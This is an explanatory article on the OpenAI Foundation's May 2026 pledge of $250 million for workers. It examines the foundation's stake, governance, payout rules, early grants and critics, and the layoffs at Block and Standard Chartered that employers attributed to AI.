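# Reactions to the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million worker pledge as OpenAI prepared to go public

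## The OpenAI Foundation and its stake in OpenAI

On 27 May 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, committed an initial $250 million to help workers and economies through disruption caused by artificial intelligence. The pledge drew comment because employers were attributing layoffs to AI and because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Much of the comment was about how large the pledge was relative to the foundation's wealth.

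In their Reuters report on the pledge, Soni and Seetharaman called the foundation one of the world's biggest charities, with a 26% stake worth $130 billion when it received the shares in 2025. Both figures were correct for October 2025 but out of date by the time of the pledge. The stake was also held in shares, which the foundation could not spend immediately.

### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

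OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary, which it controlled, to raise capital. Investors could earn only up to a cap, and any profit above it belonged to the nonprofit.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to loosen this arrangement. The subsidiary would run the business on its own as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would hire staff and pursue charity in fields such as health care, education and science. The plan faced scrutiny from the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, because both supervise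 charitable assets. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings had opened a review in October 2024, when news of a conversion first emerged. Jennings and California's Rob Bonta pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 the company announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

When the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation owned 26% of the business at closing, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. All shareholders now hold ordinary stock, whose value rises and falls in proportion for each of them.

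In exchange for its 26% stake, the foundation gave up the nonprofit's right to all profits above the caps. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, compares the old and new terms. Press reports had put the nonprofit's earlier equity at only about 2%, but its right to profits above the caps would have been worth an enormous amount if OpenAI had succeeded on the scale its founders talked about. It is hard to judge from outside whether the exchange was fair, because OpenAI had not published the caps. Jennings hired an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the deal, and Bonta agreed not to object partly because of OpenAI's assurance that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit.

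### Who controls the company

The foundation controls OpenAI through a separate class of shares, called Class N, since a 26% stake would not ordinarily give it control. As long as it holds these shares, it alone can appoint the company's directors, even if its percentage of the company falls. It can also remove directors. The agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the foundation's written approval before the company changes its mission, sells itself or creates new shares that vote on directors. Only the foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

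The power to remove directors is less exclusive. Not For Private Gain noted from the company's certificate of incorporation that other shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The foundation's ordinary stake matters here. If every share carries one vote and the foundation votes its 26% against a dismissal, the others need about 90% of the remaining votes to reach two-thirds, or about 86% if the foundation holds 22%. Both thresholds are high, and the foundation would still choose the replacements.

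The attorneys general attached 20 conditions, about a quarter of them on safety and most of the others on governance and reporting. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance it against shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. The company must also give the foundation reasonable access to its staff and technology without charge, publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and keep a majority of independent directors. California gets at least 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or to a weakening of the Class N rights.

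One condition gave OpenAI a year to name a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. By September 2026 it had not done so, according to a follow-up report by Not For Private Gain (2026). Nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, and critics believe the foundation cannot be independent with that much overlap.

California's agreement requires the foundation's board to carry out its charitable purpose. It does not set an amount the foundation must give away or a date by which it must start.

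### What the stake is worth

The $130 billion figure is 26% of OpenAI's valuation in October 2025, which was about $500 billion. A private company has no daily market price, so investors value it by multiplying the price per share in the latest deal by the total number of shares. Only a small part of OpenAI's shares has ever been sold at that price. Nobody has tested whether a buyer would pay $130 billion for a quarter of the company, and trying to sell that much at once would probably push the price down.

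A better-documented figure came on 1 December 2026, when The New York Times described OpenAI's first tax filing since the restructuring. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the main numbers. At the end of 2025 the foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity in the company, plus rights to further shares worth about $26.8 billion. It had started that year with about $14 million on hand. The $167 billion total made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

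The jump from $14 million to $167 billion in twelve months reflects the restructuring, not a donation of that size. The restructuring replaced a claim that was very hard to price, the right to profits above a cap that OpenAI had never reached, with ordinary shares that have a price. The $140.2 billion is close to the earlier estimate and implies that OpenAI was worth about $539 billion, if the foundation still owned 26% on 31 December.

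The harder question is what the stake was worth when the foundation made its pledge. In spring 2026 OpenAI finished raising $122 billion from investors at a valuation of $852 billion. It is tempting to take 26% of $852 billion, which gives $221.5 billion, but this overstates the holding. The $852 billion is what investors call a post-money valuation, meaning that it includes the new cash, and the company issued new shares in return for that cash. The foundation kept the same number of shares while the total grew. This is dilution, and the sum is simple:

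new percentage = old percentage × (value before the new money ÷ value after it)

Before the new money, the company was worth $730 billion ($852 billion minus $122 billion). The foundation's 26% stake therefore becomes about 22.3% (26% × 730 ÷ 852), worth about $190 billion. Not For Private Gain reached the same two figures, assuming that all $122 billion bought newly issued shares.

Before the round, the foundation owned 26% of a company worth $730 billion, a stake worth about $190 billion. The new shares reduced the foundation's percentage but not the dollar value of its stake, because selling new shares at a fair price does not change the value of existing ones. The foundation's gain came from the rise in the share price since October.

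OpenAI's own statement fits this reading. The first part of the round, in February, brought in $110 billion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round* gives the valuation as $730 billion before the investment and $840 billion after it. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* put the foundation's stake at over $180 billion. A 26% stake in a company valued at $840 billion would have been worth $218 billion, and OpenAI would have had good reason to advertise that larger figure if it were true.

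The exact percentage is slightly uncertain, partly because Amazon is investing in stages. It put in $15 billion at first, with another $35 billion to follow when OpenAI goes public or reaches AGI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Raises $110B at $730B Valuation in Massive Funding Round*. If Amazon receives the later shares only when it pays for them, the foundation's stake after the round was closer to 23% than 22%. New stock for employees would lower it. In either case, the stake's value stays close to $190 billion, and $250 million is about 0.13% of that.

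### The rights to further shares

The $26.8 billion in the tax filing is a separate asset that OpenAI's 26% figure leaves out. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) describes the holdings as equity and warrants. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. Under the warrant, according to OpenAI, the foundation receives "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in 2040. The further the price is above that threshold then, the more shares the foundation gets.

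A hypothetical example shows how steep this is. Suppose the shares cost $1 at the restructuring, the warrant sets a purchase price of $10, and the foundation takes its gain in stock. If the share price in 2040 is $9, the warrant is worthless. At $12, the gain is $2 for each share the warrant covers, enough to buy a sixth of a share. At $20, the gain is $10, or half a share. OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the real warrant covers when Not For Private Gain examined the terms in November 2025, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation with real figures.

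Tenfold growth from a $500 billion valuation would make OpenAI worth more than $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. The spring 2026 round put the share price at about one and a half times its October level. The $26.8 billion is therefore an estimate of what a distant and uncertain payoff is worth today, and the foundation cannot use it to pay for grants. Not For Private Gain also worried that a charity that must reach a price target by a fixed date has a reason to prefer speed when caution might be better for the public.

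### Turning shares into grants

The $140.2 billion in ordinary shares is more useful, but grantees mostly need cash. Much of the foundation's "roughly $130 billion valuation exists on paper", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). A charity in this position can sell some shares to a private buyer, borrow against them, or ask the company for money. It could also give shares away, though a small nonprofit that retrains laid-off workers would have little use for stock it could not easily sell. Press accounts of the tax filing give the size of the holdings and grants but do not specify which of these routes the foundation has taken.

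OpenAI stock could be sold privately in 2026. *OpenAI, çalışanların elindeki 7 milyar dolarlık hisseyi satın aldı* (2026), from the Turkish technology site Webrazzi, reported that the company bought $7 billion of shares from current and former employees in August at the $852 billion valuation. The same month, *Thrive Capital's first investor letter shows how completely OpenAI has come to define it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Thrive, a venture capital firm and OpenAI backer, was selling part of its stake. The employees' sale was 28 times the size of the worker pledge. To raise $250 million at the same $852 billion valuation, the foundation would need to sell about 0.03% of the company. The fact that its wealth is not cash therefore does little to explain why it pledged $250 million and not, say, $1 billion.

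The objection has more force for much larger sums, which a listing would make easier to raise. A listing, or initial public offering (IPO), is a company's first sale of shares to the public on a stock exchange. OpenAI had taken a first step by June 2026, when it announced a confidential filing with the US securities regulator. After a listing, the foundation's shares would have a price every trading day and many possible buyers, so it could sell a little each month without negotiating each deal. It would probably have to wait at first, since large existing holders usually agree not to sell for some months after an IPO. Even after that, heavy selling by the controlling shareholder would worry investors.

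A listing would also dilute the foundation again if the company sold new shares, as companies usually do to raise money when they go public. Amazon's $35 billion would come due at the same time. As in the spring round, the foundation's stake could shrink as a percentage without losing value, depending on the price of the new shares. If OpenAI listed at a price below the last private round, the foundation's stake would lose value on paper, as would those of other shareholders.

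The foundation's control over OpenAI may not survive an IPO intact. The Class N shares should keep their powers, since the company cannot weaken them without the foundation's approval and notice to the attorneys general. But new investors may ask the foundation for that approval, and it could agree. In September 2026, with a listing reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that the foundation would keep its power over the board and that the safety committee would keep its contractual rights.

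### Why there is no minimum payout

Most large American foundations must spend a minimum amount each year. Tax law divides charities into private foundations and public charities. A private foundation typically gets its money from one family or company, and it must pay out about 5% of its assets each year. Congress imposed a payout rule in 1969 because a rich donor could otherwise take a tax deduction, keep the money invested for decades and give almost none of it away. A public charity, such as a hospital or a food bank, normally depends on support from many donors or on fees for its services. It has no minimum payout, on the theory that it must keep spending on its work to keep that support.

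The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity despite its name. OpenAI's founders chose that form in 2015, as OpenAI (2025) recalled in a letter to California's attorney general, when they needed to collect donations and had no valuable company to own. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* how and why the nonprofit still qualifies, although some commentators thought its legal category had changed when it took its new name in October 2025. The rationale for public charity status fits it badly, however, because almost all of its wealth is shares in one company, and it would stay rich even if the public never gave it another dollar.

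The exemption matters because five per cent of the foundation's $140.2 billion in equity is about $7 billion a year. At the spring 2026 valuation it would be about $9.5 billion, more than the entire August purchase from employees. The foundation gave about $41 million in 2025, though it held its shares for only the last two months of that year. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, 凤凰网 reported. That is a large programme for almost any other charity, but well under 1% of the foundation's assets.

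Neither current law nor the attorneys general require the foundation to give away a minimum amount each year, so its board decides how much to give. A strict 5% rule might have been difficult to meet when its OpenAI shares had no public market, and having to sell $9.5 billion of stock every year could have lowered the price of the rest.

### Taylor's argument

On the day the restructuring closed, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, made OpenAI's case for the arrangement in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). He argued that the company's success supports the charity's work, because the foundation has more to give when its stake rises in value. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives." The old structure promised it only the profits above the caps, which might have arrived very late or never.

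The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI rose from $130 billion to about $190 billion in roughly five months, without any donations. The foundation can give more as its stake grows, but its board has to decide to sell shares, and nearly all of the board's members also have duties to the company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which owes its wealth to the drug company it controls, shows that this model can pay for charity on a very large scale. Critics who spoke to The Chronicle of Philanthropy responded that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and a long record of large, predictable yearly grants.

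Taylor said the foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health and curing diseases, and to what he called technical solutions to AI resilience, meaning protection against the risks that AI brings. The commitment had no timetable and did not include help for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

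## Early grants and early criticism, October 2025 to March 2026

The main complaints about the OpenAI Foundation had appeared in print by January 2026, four months before it pledged money for workers. By then it had awarded $40.5 million in grants, which leaders of some other charities considered a poor start for an organisation of its size.

### The first grants

The nonprofit's own activities shrank after it set up the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, Beaty (2026) reported for the Associated Press (AP) that the nonprofit's tax filings list $51 million in expenses for 2018 and $3.3 million for 2019. In 2024 the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, warned Beaty that these forms are a poor guide to OpenAI's charitable work. He thought it equally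 important to ask whether the product itself serves humanity, which is hard to judge from a tax return.

OpenAI began to revive the nonprofit's giving in spring 2025, during its negotiations with the attorneys general. It appointed a temporary commission of nonprofit figures, including the labour organiser Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, a health foundation. Fortune (2025) suggested that philanthropy may have been only part of the motive, since OpenAI needed the approval of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The commission, whose advice was not binding, held forums across California, recommended a fund for community groups and a clearer separation between the charity and the business, and then disbanded.

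In July 2025 OpenAI promised $50 million for the community fund. *A People-First AI Fund* (2025) invited applications from American charities with annual budgets below $10 million. Alongside AI literacy and community projects, the fund already offered money for "economic opportunity", which included preparing young people for future jobs and helping workers build economic security.

About 3,000 groups applied to the OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund. In December 2025 the foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 of them and kept the remaining $9.5 million for a second round in 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. About one applicant in fourteen received a grant, and the average grant was about $195,000.

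Recipients could spend the money as they chose. Outside advisers reviewed the applications and the board made the final decisions, according to *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025), an AP report published in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Few of the recipients specialised in technology. A youth orchestra group in Pittsburgh received $90,000, equal to a tenth of its annual budget. Its proposals included studying an app that would bookmark a rehearsal recording whenever the conductor gave a cue. Grants like this one have little to do with layoffs, though they may help a small charity a great deal.

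### Don Howard on the size of the grants

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) pointed out that the first round was OpenAI's largest outside gift up to that point but still a small fraction of the foundation's equity. It amounted to about 0.03% of $130 billion. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a California grant maker focused on low-income workers, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in January 2026 that this was "an embarrassingly small amount of money to commit to nonprofits."

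Howard's comparison is slightly unfair to the first round. OpenAI settled on $50 million in July, three months before the foundation received its stake, so it was not deciding how to spend $130 billion. But the board could have added to the amount after October. OpenAI did not reply when the Chronicle asked how much the foundation expected to give each year relative to its assets.

The $25 billion commitment was a much larger promise, equal to about 19% of the stake in October 2025. Taylor said the health money would first fund open datasets and scientists. The AI resilience money would pay for protection comparable to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. The commitment had no timetable, and its value depends heavily on one. Spread over five years, it would be $5 billion a year, or nearly 4% of the October stake, not far below the 5% minimum for private foundations,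 but over 25 years it would be less than 1% a year. OpenAI declined to tell the Chronicle which was closer to its plans.

### The shared board

Other critics were less concerned about the amount than about who controlled it. Many of them belonged to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, unions and foundations that formed when OpenAI was considering ending nonprofit control. San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* summarises a petition in which members had asked Bonta to halt the conversion, calculate the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and make OpenAI transfer that amount to independent nonprofits. The signatories thought the assets could be worth as much as $300 billion, more than twice the value of the stake the foundation eventually received.

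OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control, as the coalition had wanted, and members commended Bonta for listening to them, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*. They remained unhappy with the valuation and with the OpenAI Foundation's lack of independence.

Judith Bell, chief impact officer at the San Francisco Foundation and a leading voice in the coalition, objected that the same people could serve on both boards. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," she said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), two days after the restructuring closed. In January, Orson Aguilar, who heads the advocacy group LatinoProsperity and helps lead the coalition, asked the Chronicle whether the organisation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk," referring to OpenAI's chief executive. Aguilar could not see how nearly the same directors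 could pursue a charitable mission and maximise a company's profits.

Some grants could put these directors in difficulty. If a university asked the foundation to pay for a study of whether ChatGPT was replacing call centre workers, they should welcome a clear answer as directors of the charity, but as directors of the company they would know that a bad answer could drive away customers or invite regulation. Bell and Aguilar objected to having the same people make both judgments, so they did not need to show that the board had ever refused such a grant. But their evidence came from the governance structure, since the foundation had made only one round of grants.

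Catherine Bracy, the founder of the nonprofit TechEquity and another coalition member, called the foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", meaning charitable spending that a company runs itself, usually with its reputation in mind. She added that the description would fit whether the foundation spent $50 million or $50 billion. A larger pledge could therefore at least partly satisfy Howard, but it would not address Bracy's objection, because she wanted the foundation to be independent of the company.

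The coalition was still pressing this point three weeks before the pledge. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that the coalition asked Bonta on 6 May 2026 to reopen the agreement. It wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before any public listing and a new review of whether the foundation's governance protected those assets from conflicts of interest.

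### Health insurers and Novo Nordisk

Bell's model for a better arrangement came from California's health insurers. In the 1990s, the state let several nonprofit insurers become for-profit companies only after they had preserved their charitable assets for the public. The assets went to new foundations with their own boards, including the California Endowment, which Ross had helped to create. CalMatters reported that Blue Cross of California gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Bell concluded from these cases that a nonprofit's assets belong to the public and need independent managers.

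The insurers' foundations also received shares, so payment in stock does not set OpenAI apart. The important difference is that those foundations were separate from the companies that had produced their wealth. Unlike them, OpenAI's foundation is supposed to control the company and stop it from releasing a dangerous model. Complete separation, as with the insurers, would have ended that control. But a foundation with its own directors could hold the same special voting shares, so OpenAI did not need two nearly identical boards to keep the nonprofit in charge. The precedent supports Bell on independence but offers little guidance on how such a foundation should supervise an AI company.

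The coalition also planned to urge the foundation to diversify its assets in case the AI boom collapsed. Diversifying would make it more like the insurers' foundations. It would also require the foundation to sell OpenAI shares faster than it needed to fund its grants, so it would miss some of the gains if the company kept growing.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation seems a closer match, because it still controls the drug company that made it rich. But the critics' claim that its board is fully independent was out of date by January 2026. Lars Rebien Sørensen became chair of the company on 14 November 2025, after seven directors stepped down (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, already chaired the foundation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Novo Chairman's Power Grab Leaves No Doubt About Who's in Charge* (2025). The foundation and the company therefore had the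 same chair, just as Taylor chairs both of OpenAI's boards.

In Denmark, however, the overlap arose when the foundation's chair took charge of the company after a boardroom dispute over how fast it should change. Aguilar and Bell feared the opposite at OpenAI, that the company would run the foundation. The critics' other point, about regular yearly grants, remained valid. OpenAI's foundation was too new to have a comparable record.

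### "Grantwashing" and the $2 million programme

The Chronicle also reported that some observers had accused OpenAI of "grantwashing" over a $2 million research programme. The charge comes from *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (2025), by J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University and Avriel Epps of the University of California, Riverside. They use the word for a company paying small sums for research into its own harms while withholding what researchers need to find answers.

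They were criticising the company. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) announced the programme as part of the company's safety work, with winners chosen by a panel that included company researchers. The foundation had no stated role. The charge is therefore weak evidence about the foundation's giving, but it helps explain why academics were suspicious of money from anything called OpenAI.

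Matias and Epps made a good case that the programme was too small. Its grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, whereas the median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024. At the maximum grant size, $2 million would pay for only 20 projects, and more than 1,000 researchers and teams applied. Their larger concern was that OpenAI was not offering records of how people use ChatGPT, which outside scientists need to study whether it harms users. They also worried that courts and grieving families would distrust any scientist who had taken the company's money.

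Matias and Epps went too far in writing that underfunded studies "inevitably produce inconclusive results." OpenAI had asked for datasets, tests and accounts of how people talk about mental illness, some of which cost far less than a clinical study. The conflict of interest is harder to dismiss because OpenAI wanted results that could inform its own safety work. Matias and Epps proposed that AI companies give 3 to 5% of their research budgets to independent safety science, based on the share that the Human Genome Project set aside for ethical and social questions.

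### The subpoenas

OpenAI had also subpoenaed documents from some of its critics while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor. Musk sought $134 billion and accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. OpenAI called the suit baseless. In January 2026 the judge refused to dismiss one of Musk's central claims, though she found the evidence unclear, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

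The San Francisco Foundation, where Bell works, had to answer questions about its organising, its funding and any ties to Musk. A sheriff served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, at his home. Calvin said it demanded his communications with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, a state law on AI transparency that Encode had supported. Tyler Johnston's watchdog group, The Midas Project, got a nearly identical demand that also covered its contacts with journalists. The Decoder reported both men's accounts in *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Johnston noted that the demands arrived in the weeks before the attorneys general ruled on the restructuring.

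OpenAI's explanation was that competitors might be paying its critics. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case and that sheriffs routinely deliver subpoenas. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, wanted to know whether the groups' funders owned shares in rival companies. The question was fair in principle, since Musk had founded a competing AI company in 2023. The groups denied any connection. One of OpenAI's clues was that a critic lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC, a company its owners had named after their street.

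Kwon's defence explains why OpenAI asked about Musk's money, but not why it needed a small group's communications with lawmakers about a transparency bill. Johnston said he would gladly have answered a simple question about whether Musk paid him. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that the company should avoid becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one."

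### Ross's account and a grant to a critic

Ross called the subpoenas "distressing", but he was more sympathetic to OpenAI than the coalition was. He had watched the organisation from inside the commission and described an unresolved "epic struggle between mission and profit". Bracy saw the foundation as already a branch of the business, while Ross thought it could still become an important philanthropy or could come second to the company's commercial goals. He had helped to set up an independent foundation, so he knew what the coalition was asking for.

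The foundation also gave money to one of its critics. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups that belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, received $450,000 in the first round, more than twice the average grant. Its executive director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told the Chronicle that the application was fairly light and that the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond the standard ones for American charities. PICO planned to stay in the coalition and keep pressing the foundation to give more. The grant counts against the idea that the foundation used its first round to reward friends and punish opponents, but it is a single case, and a group that hopes for a second grant may soften its criticism even if no clause requires it to.

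### The promise of March 2026

On 24 March 2026 the foundation set its first deadline for large-scale spending. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026), Bret Taylor wrote that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programmes. This was almost 25 times the December awards. Some of it would count towards the $25 billion commitment, which would take at least 25 years to fulfil at $1 billion a year, but Taylor described the year as a period of rapid growth, so spending might increase in later years.

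The foundation added jobs to its main subjects in March, having left them out of the $25 billion commitment. Its plans for jobs were the vaguest. Jacob Trefethen led the health programme, which had three areas to start with, including Alzheimer's disease. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba led the work on AI resilience, which included children's safety and protection against biological threats. For jobs, Taylor named no leader or projects. He said that the foundation was talking to unions, economists and small business owners, intended to spend "substantial resources", and would share more "in the coming weeks". The foundation gave details nine weeks later, when it announced the pledge.

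The AP ran its story under a neutral headline about ensuring that AI "benefits all of humanity". In it, Beaty wrote that the money would support health research and try to reduce some of AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, especially children's. Fortune republished the report the next morning as *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026), a headline that continued "that it thinks AI will destroy."

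Fortune's headline did not match its article. It implied that the whole $1 billion was for jobs, although jobs were one purpose among several and had no budget of their own. It also attributed to the foundation a prediction that Taylor had not made in his announcement, where he wrote only that AI would "change the nature of work" and bring both challenges and opportunities. Two months before the pledge, at least one large publication was already presenting the foundation's money as compensation for jobs that OpenAI's technology would eliminate. Anyone who remembered only that headline could have mistaken the $250 million pledge in May for a cut from $1 billion.

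## Layoffs attributed to AI before the pledge

American employers attributed about 49,000 job cuts to AI in the first four months of 2026, but it was much less clear how many AI had actually caused. The best evidence of harm concerned young people whom companies had not hired, and layoff counts don't include them.

In their report on the pledge, Soni and Seetharaman wrote that Block and Standard Chartered had explicitly attributed recent layoffs to AI efficiencies. Block, an American payments company, dismissed nearly half its staff within months, but Standard Chartered, a London-based bank, had only announced a plan for layoffs through 2030.

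### Block

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced on 26 February 2026 that it would lay off more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that a much smaller team, "using the tools we're building, can do more and do it better" (Kurtenbach, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*, 2026). He also predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year (Angelo, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*, 2026).

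Block's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed the same day, describes the cuts more blandly, as a way to "better align our organizational structure with our operating model and strategic priorities." The body of the filing mentions AI only in its list of risks, which includes the possibility that AI won't bring the expected benefits. Lawyers write these documents cautiously, so the difference in wording is weak evidence against Dorsey's account.

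Critics attributed the layoffs to overhiring. Block's workforce grew from 3,835 in 2019 to 12,430 in 2022, according to Small (2026), in *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People, Blaming ‘AI Innovation.’ Critics Blame ‘AI-Washing.’* Its share price had fallen by roughly 40% since the start of 2025. Zachary Gunn, an analyst at Financial Technology Partners, blamed "the business being bloated for so long" in *Jack Dorsey’s 4,000 job cuts at Block arouse suspicions of AI-washing* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by The Star. Block was already cutting staff three weeks before the layoffs, when Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported in *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* that managers were warning hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs.

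Dan Dolev, an analyst at the investment bank Mizuho, thought that "the vast majority of these cuts were probably not due to AI," according to Futurism's *Block Bloat*. Aaron Zamost, Dorsey's former head of communications, heard from former colleagues that Block had shrunk its policy team and eliminated diversity roles, which looked to him like ordinary cost management, Gizmodo reported. Current and former staff also insisted that AI could not replace the people who had left, according to Human Resources Director's *Inside Block's major lay-off*. Richard Hesse, a technical lead, was at first the only member of his team to keep his job. He spent days persuading managers that he could not maintain critical systems alone, and Block rehired several of his colleagues, SightsIn Plus reported. A few rehires out of 4,000 layoffs suggest that Block cut some teams carelessly, but they don't show whether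 it needed the other workers it laid off.

Dorsey conceded that Block had "over-hired during COVID" but said it had since fixed the problem. His finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, answered the critics with figures in an interview, *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026). Gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed there while the company grew to around 13,000 people. It then rose to about $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and Block's targets implied about $2 million for 2026.

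The early figures are a reasonable reply, because profit per employee would normally fall at a company that was hiring people it did not need. The later figures are less useful. Block's in-house AI agent, goose, had been in use for only about 18 months by March 2026, so it can explain little of the improvement in 2024. The jump to $2 million follows mostly from the expected growth and the staff cuts. Block expected gross profit to grow by 18% while it cut at least 40% of its staff, and 1.18 ÷ 0.6 is about 1.97. Profit per employee would nearly double if the remaining employees could sustain that growth, whether AI had taken over the work of those who left or that work had been unnecessary.

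Block's gross profit in the second quarter of 2026 was 25% higher than a year earlier, and the company raised its forecast for the year, according to Payments Dive (2026). Dorsey was right, at least for the first few months, that Block could manage with far fewer people, but the same result would follow if Gunn's explanation is correct.

### Standard Chartered

On 19 May 2026, eight days before the pledge, Standard Chartered said it would cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030. About 52,000 people held such roles, so 15% is about 7,800 jobs, or just under a tenth of the bank's total staff. Reuters reported more than 7,000 cuts that day and nearly 8,000 the next. Bill Winters, the chief executive, expected most of the cuts to be in back offices in cities such as Chennai, Bengaluru, Kuala Lumpur and Warsaw.

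Standard Chartered CEO Bill Winters told reporters that the bank's plan to cut over 7,000 jobs was "not cost-cutting". He said the bank was in some cases replacing "lower-value human capital" with investment, according to a Reuters story carried by Aaj TV, *StanChart to cut over 7,000 jobs* (2026). The phrase caused more anger than the plan. Winters told staff the next day that the headlines had taken him out of context, Li reported in *StanChart CEO seeks to reassure staff over AI-linked job cuts* (2026). He later apologised for his choice of words, but the apology did not satisfy one of the world's largest union federations, according to Bloomberg's *Bill Winters ‘Lower-Value Human’ Apology Not Enough for Unions* (2026).

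Hong Kong's banking regulator asked Standard Chartered whether it was using AI as a pretext to cut staff, according to unnamed people familiar with the discussions cited by Bloomberg News and reported in Reuters' *Regulators question StanChart following CEO Winters' AI comments amid job cuts* (2026). The regulator had grounds to ask, since the bank promised shareholders in the same announcement a return of over 15% in 2028, more than three percentage points higher than in 2025. Even if AI can do the work well, replacing staff with cheaper software is still a way to cut costs.

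Winters had promised retraining and said that some staff would move to other roles, so nobody knew how many people would lose their jobs. It was therefore premature for Soni and Seetharaman to call this a recent layoff, since the bank had announced the four-year plan the week before.

### The Challenger count

The most widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Every month it adds up the job cuts US-based employers announce and sorts them by the reason employers give. It has had a category for AI since 2023.

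At the time of the pledge, the count of job cuts in 2026 for which employers cited AI was 49,135, or 16% of the 300,749 cuts announced by the end of April. The figure for all of 2025 was 54,836. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for May, published on 4 June, a week after the pledge, added 38,579 cuts. That brought the total since January to 87,714, or 22% of all cuts.

The share of announced cuts attributed to AI rose from 7% in January to 25% in March, 26% in April and 40% in May. The early totals were small enough for one company to affect them greatly. Subtracting the other months from the total leaves only about 5,000 AI-attributed cuts for February, so Block's 4,000 probably made up most of them, if Challenger counted them under AI.

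CME Group (2026), a financial exchange operator, warns investors in its guide to the figures to treat them with caution because they do not separate cuts planned for the near future from more distant ones. The figures also depend on employers' own explanations, so they overstate AI layoffs when companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and understate them when companies replace staff with software and call it restructuring. They almost certainly exclude Standard Chartered's cuts, since the bank is British and most of the affected jobs are in Asia and Poland.

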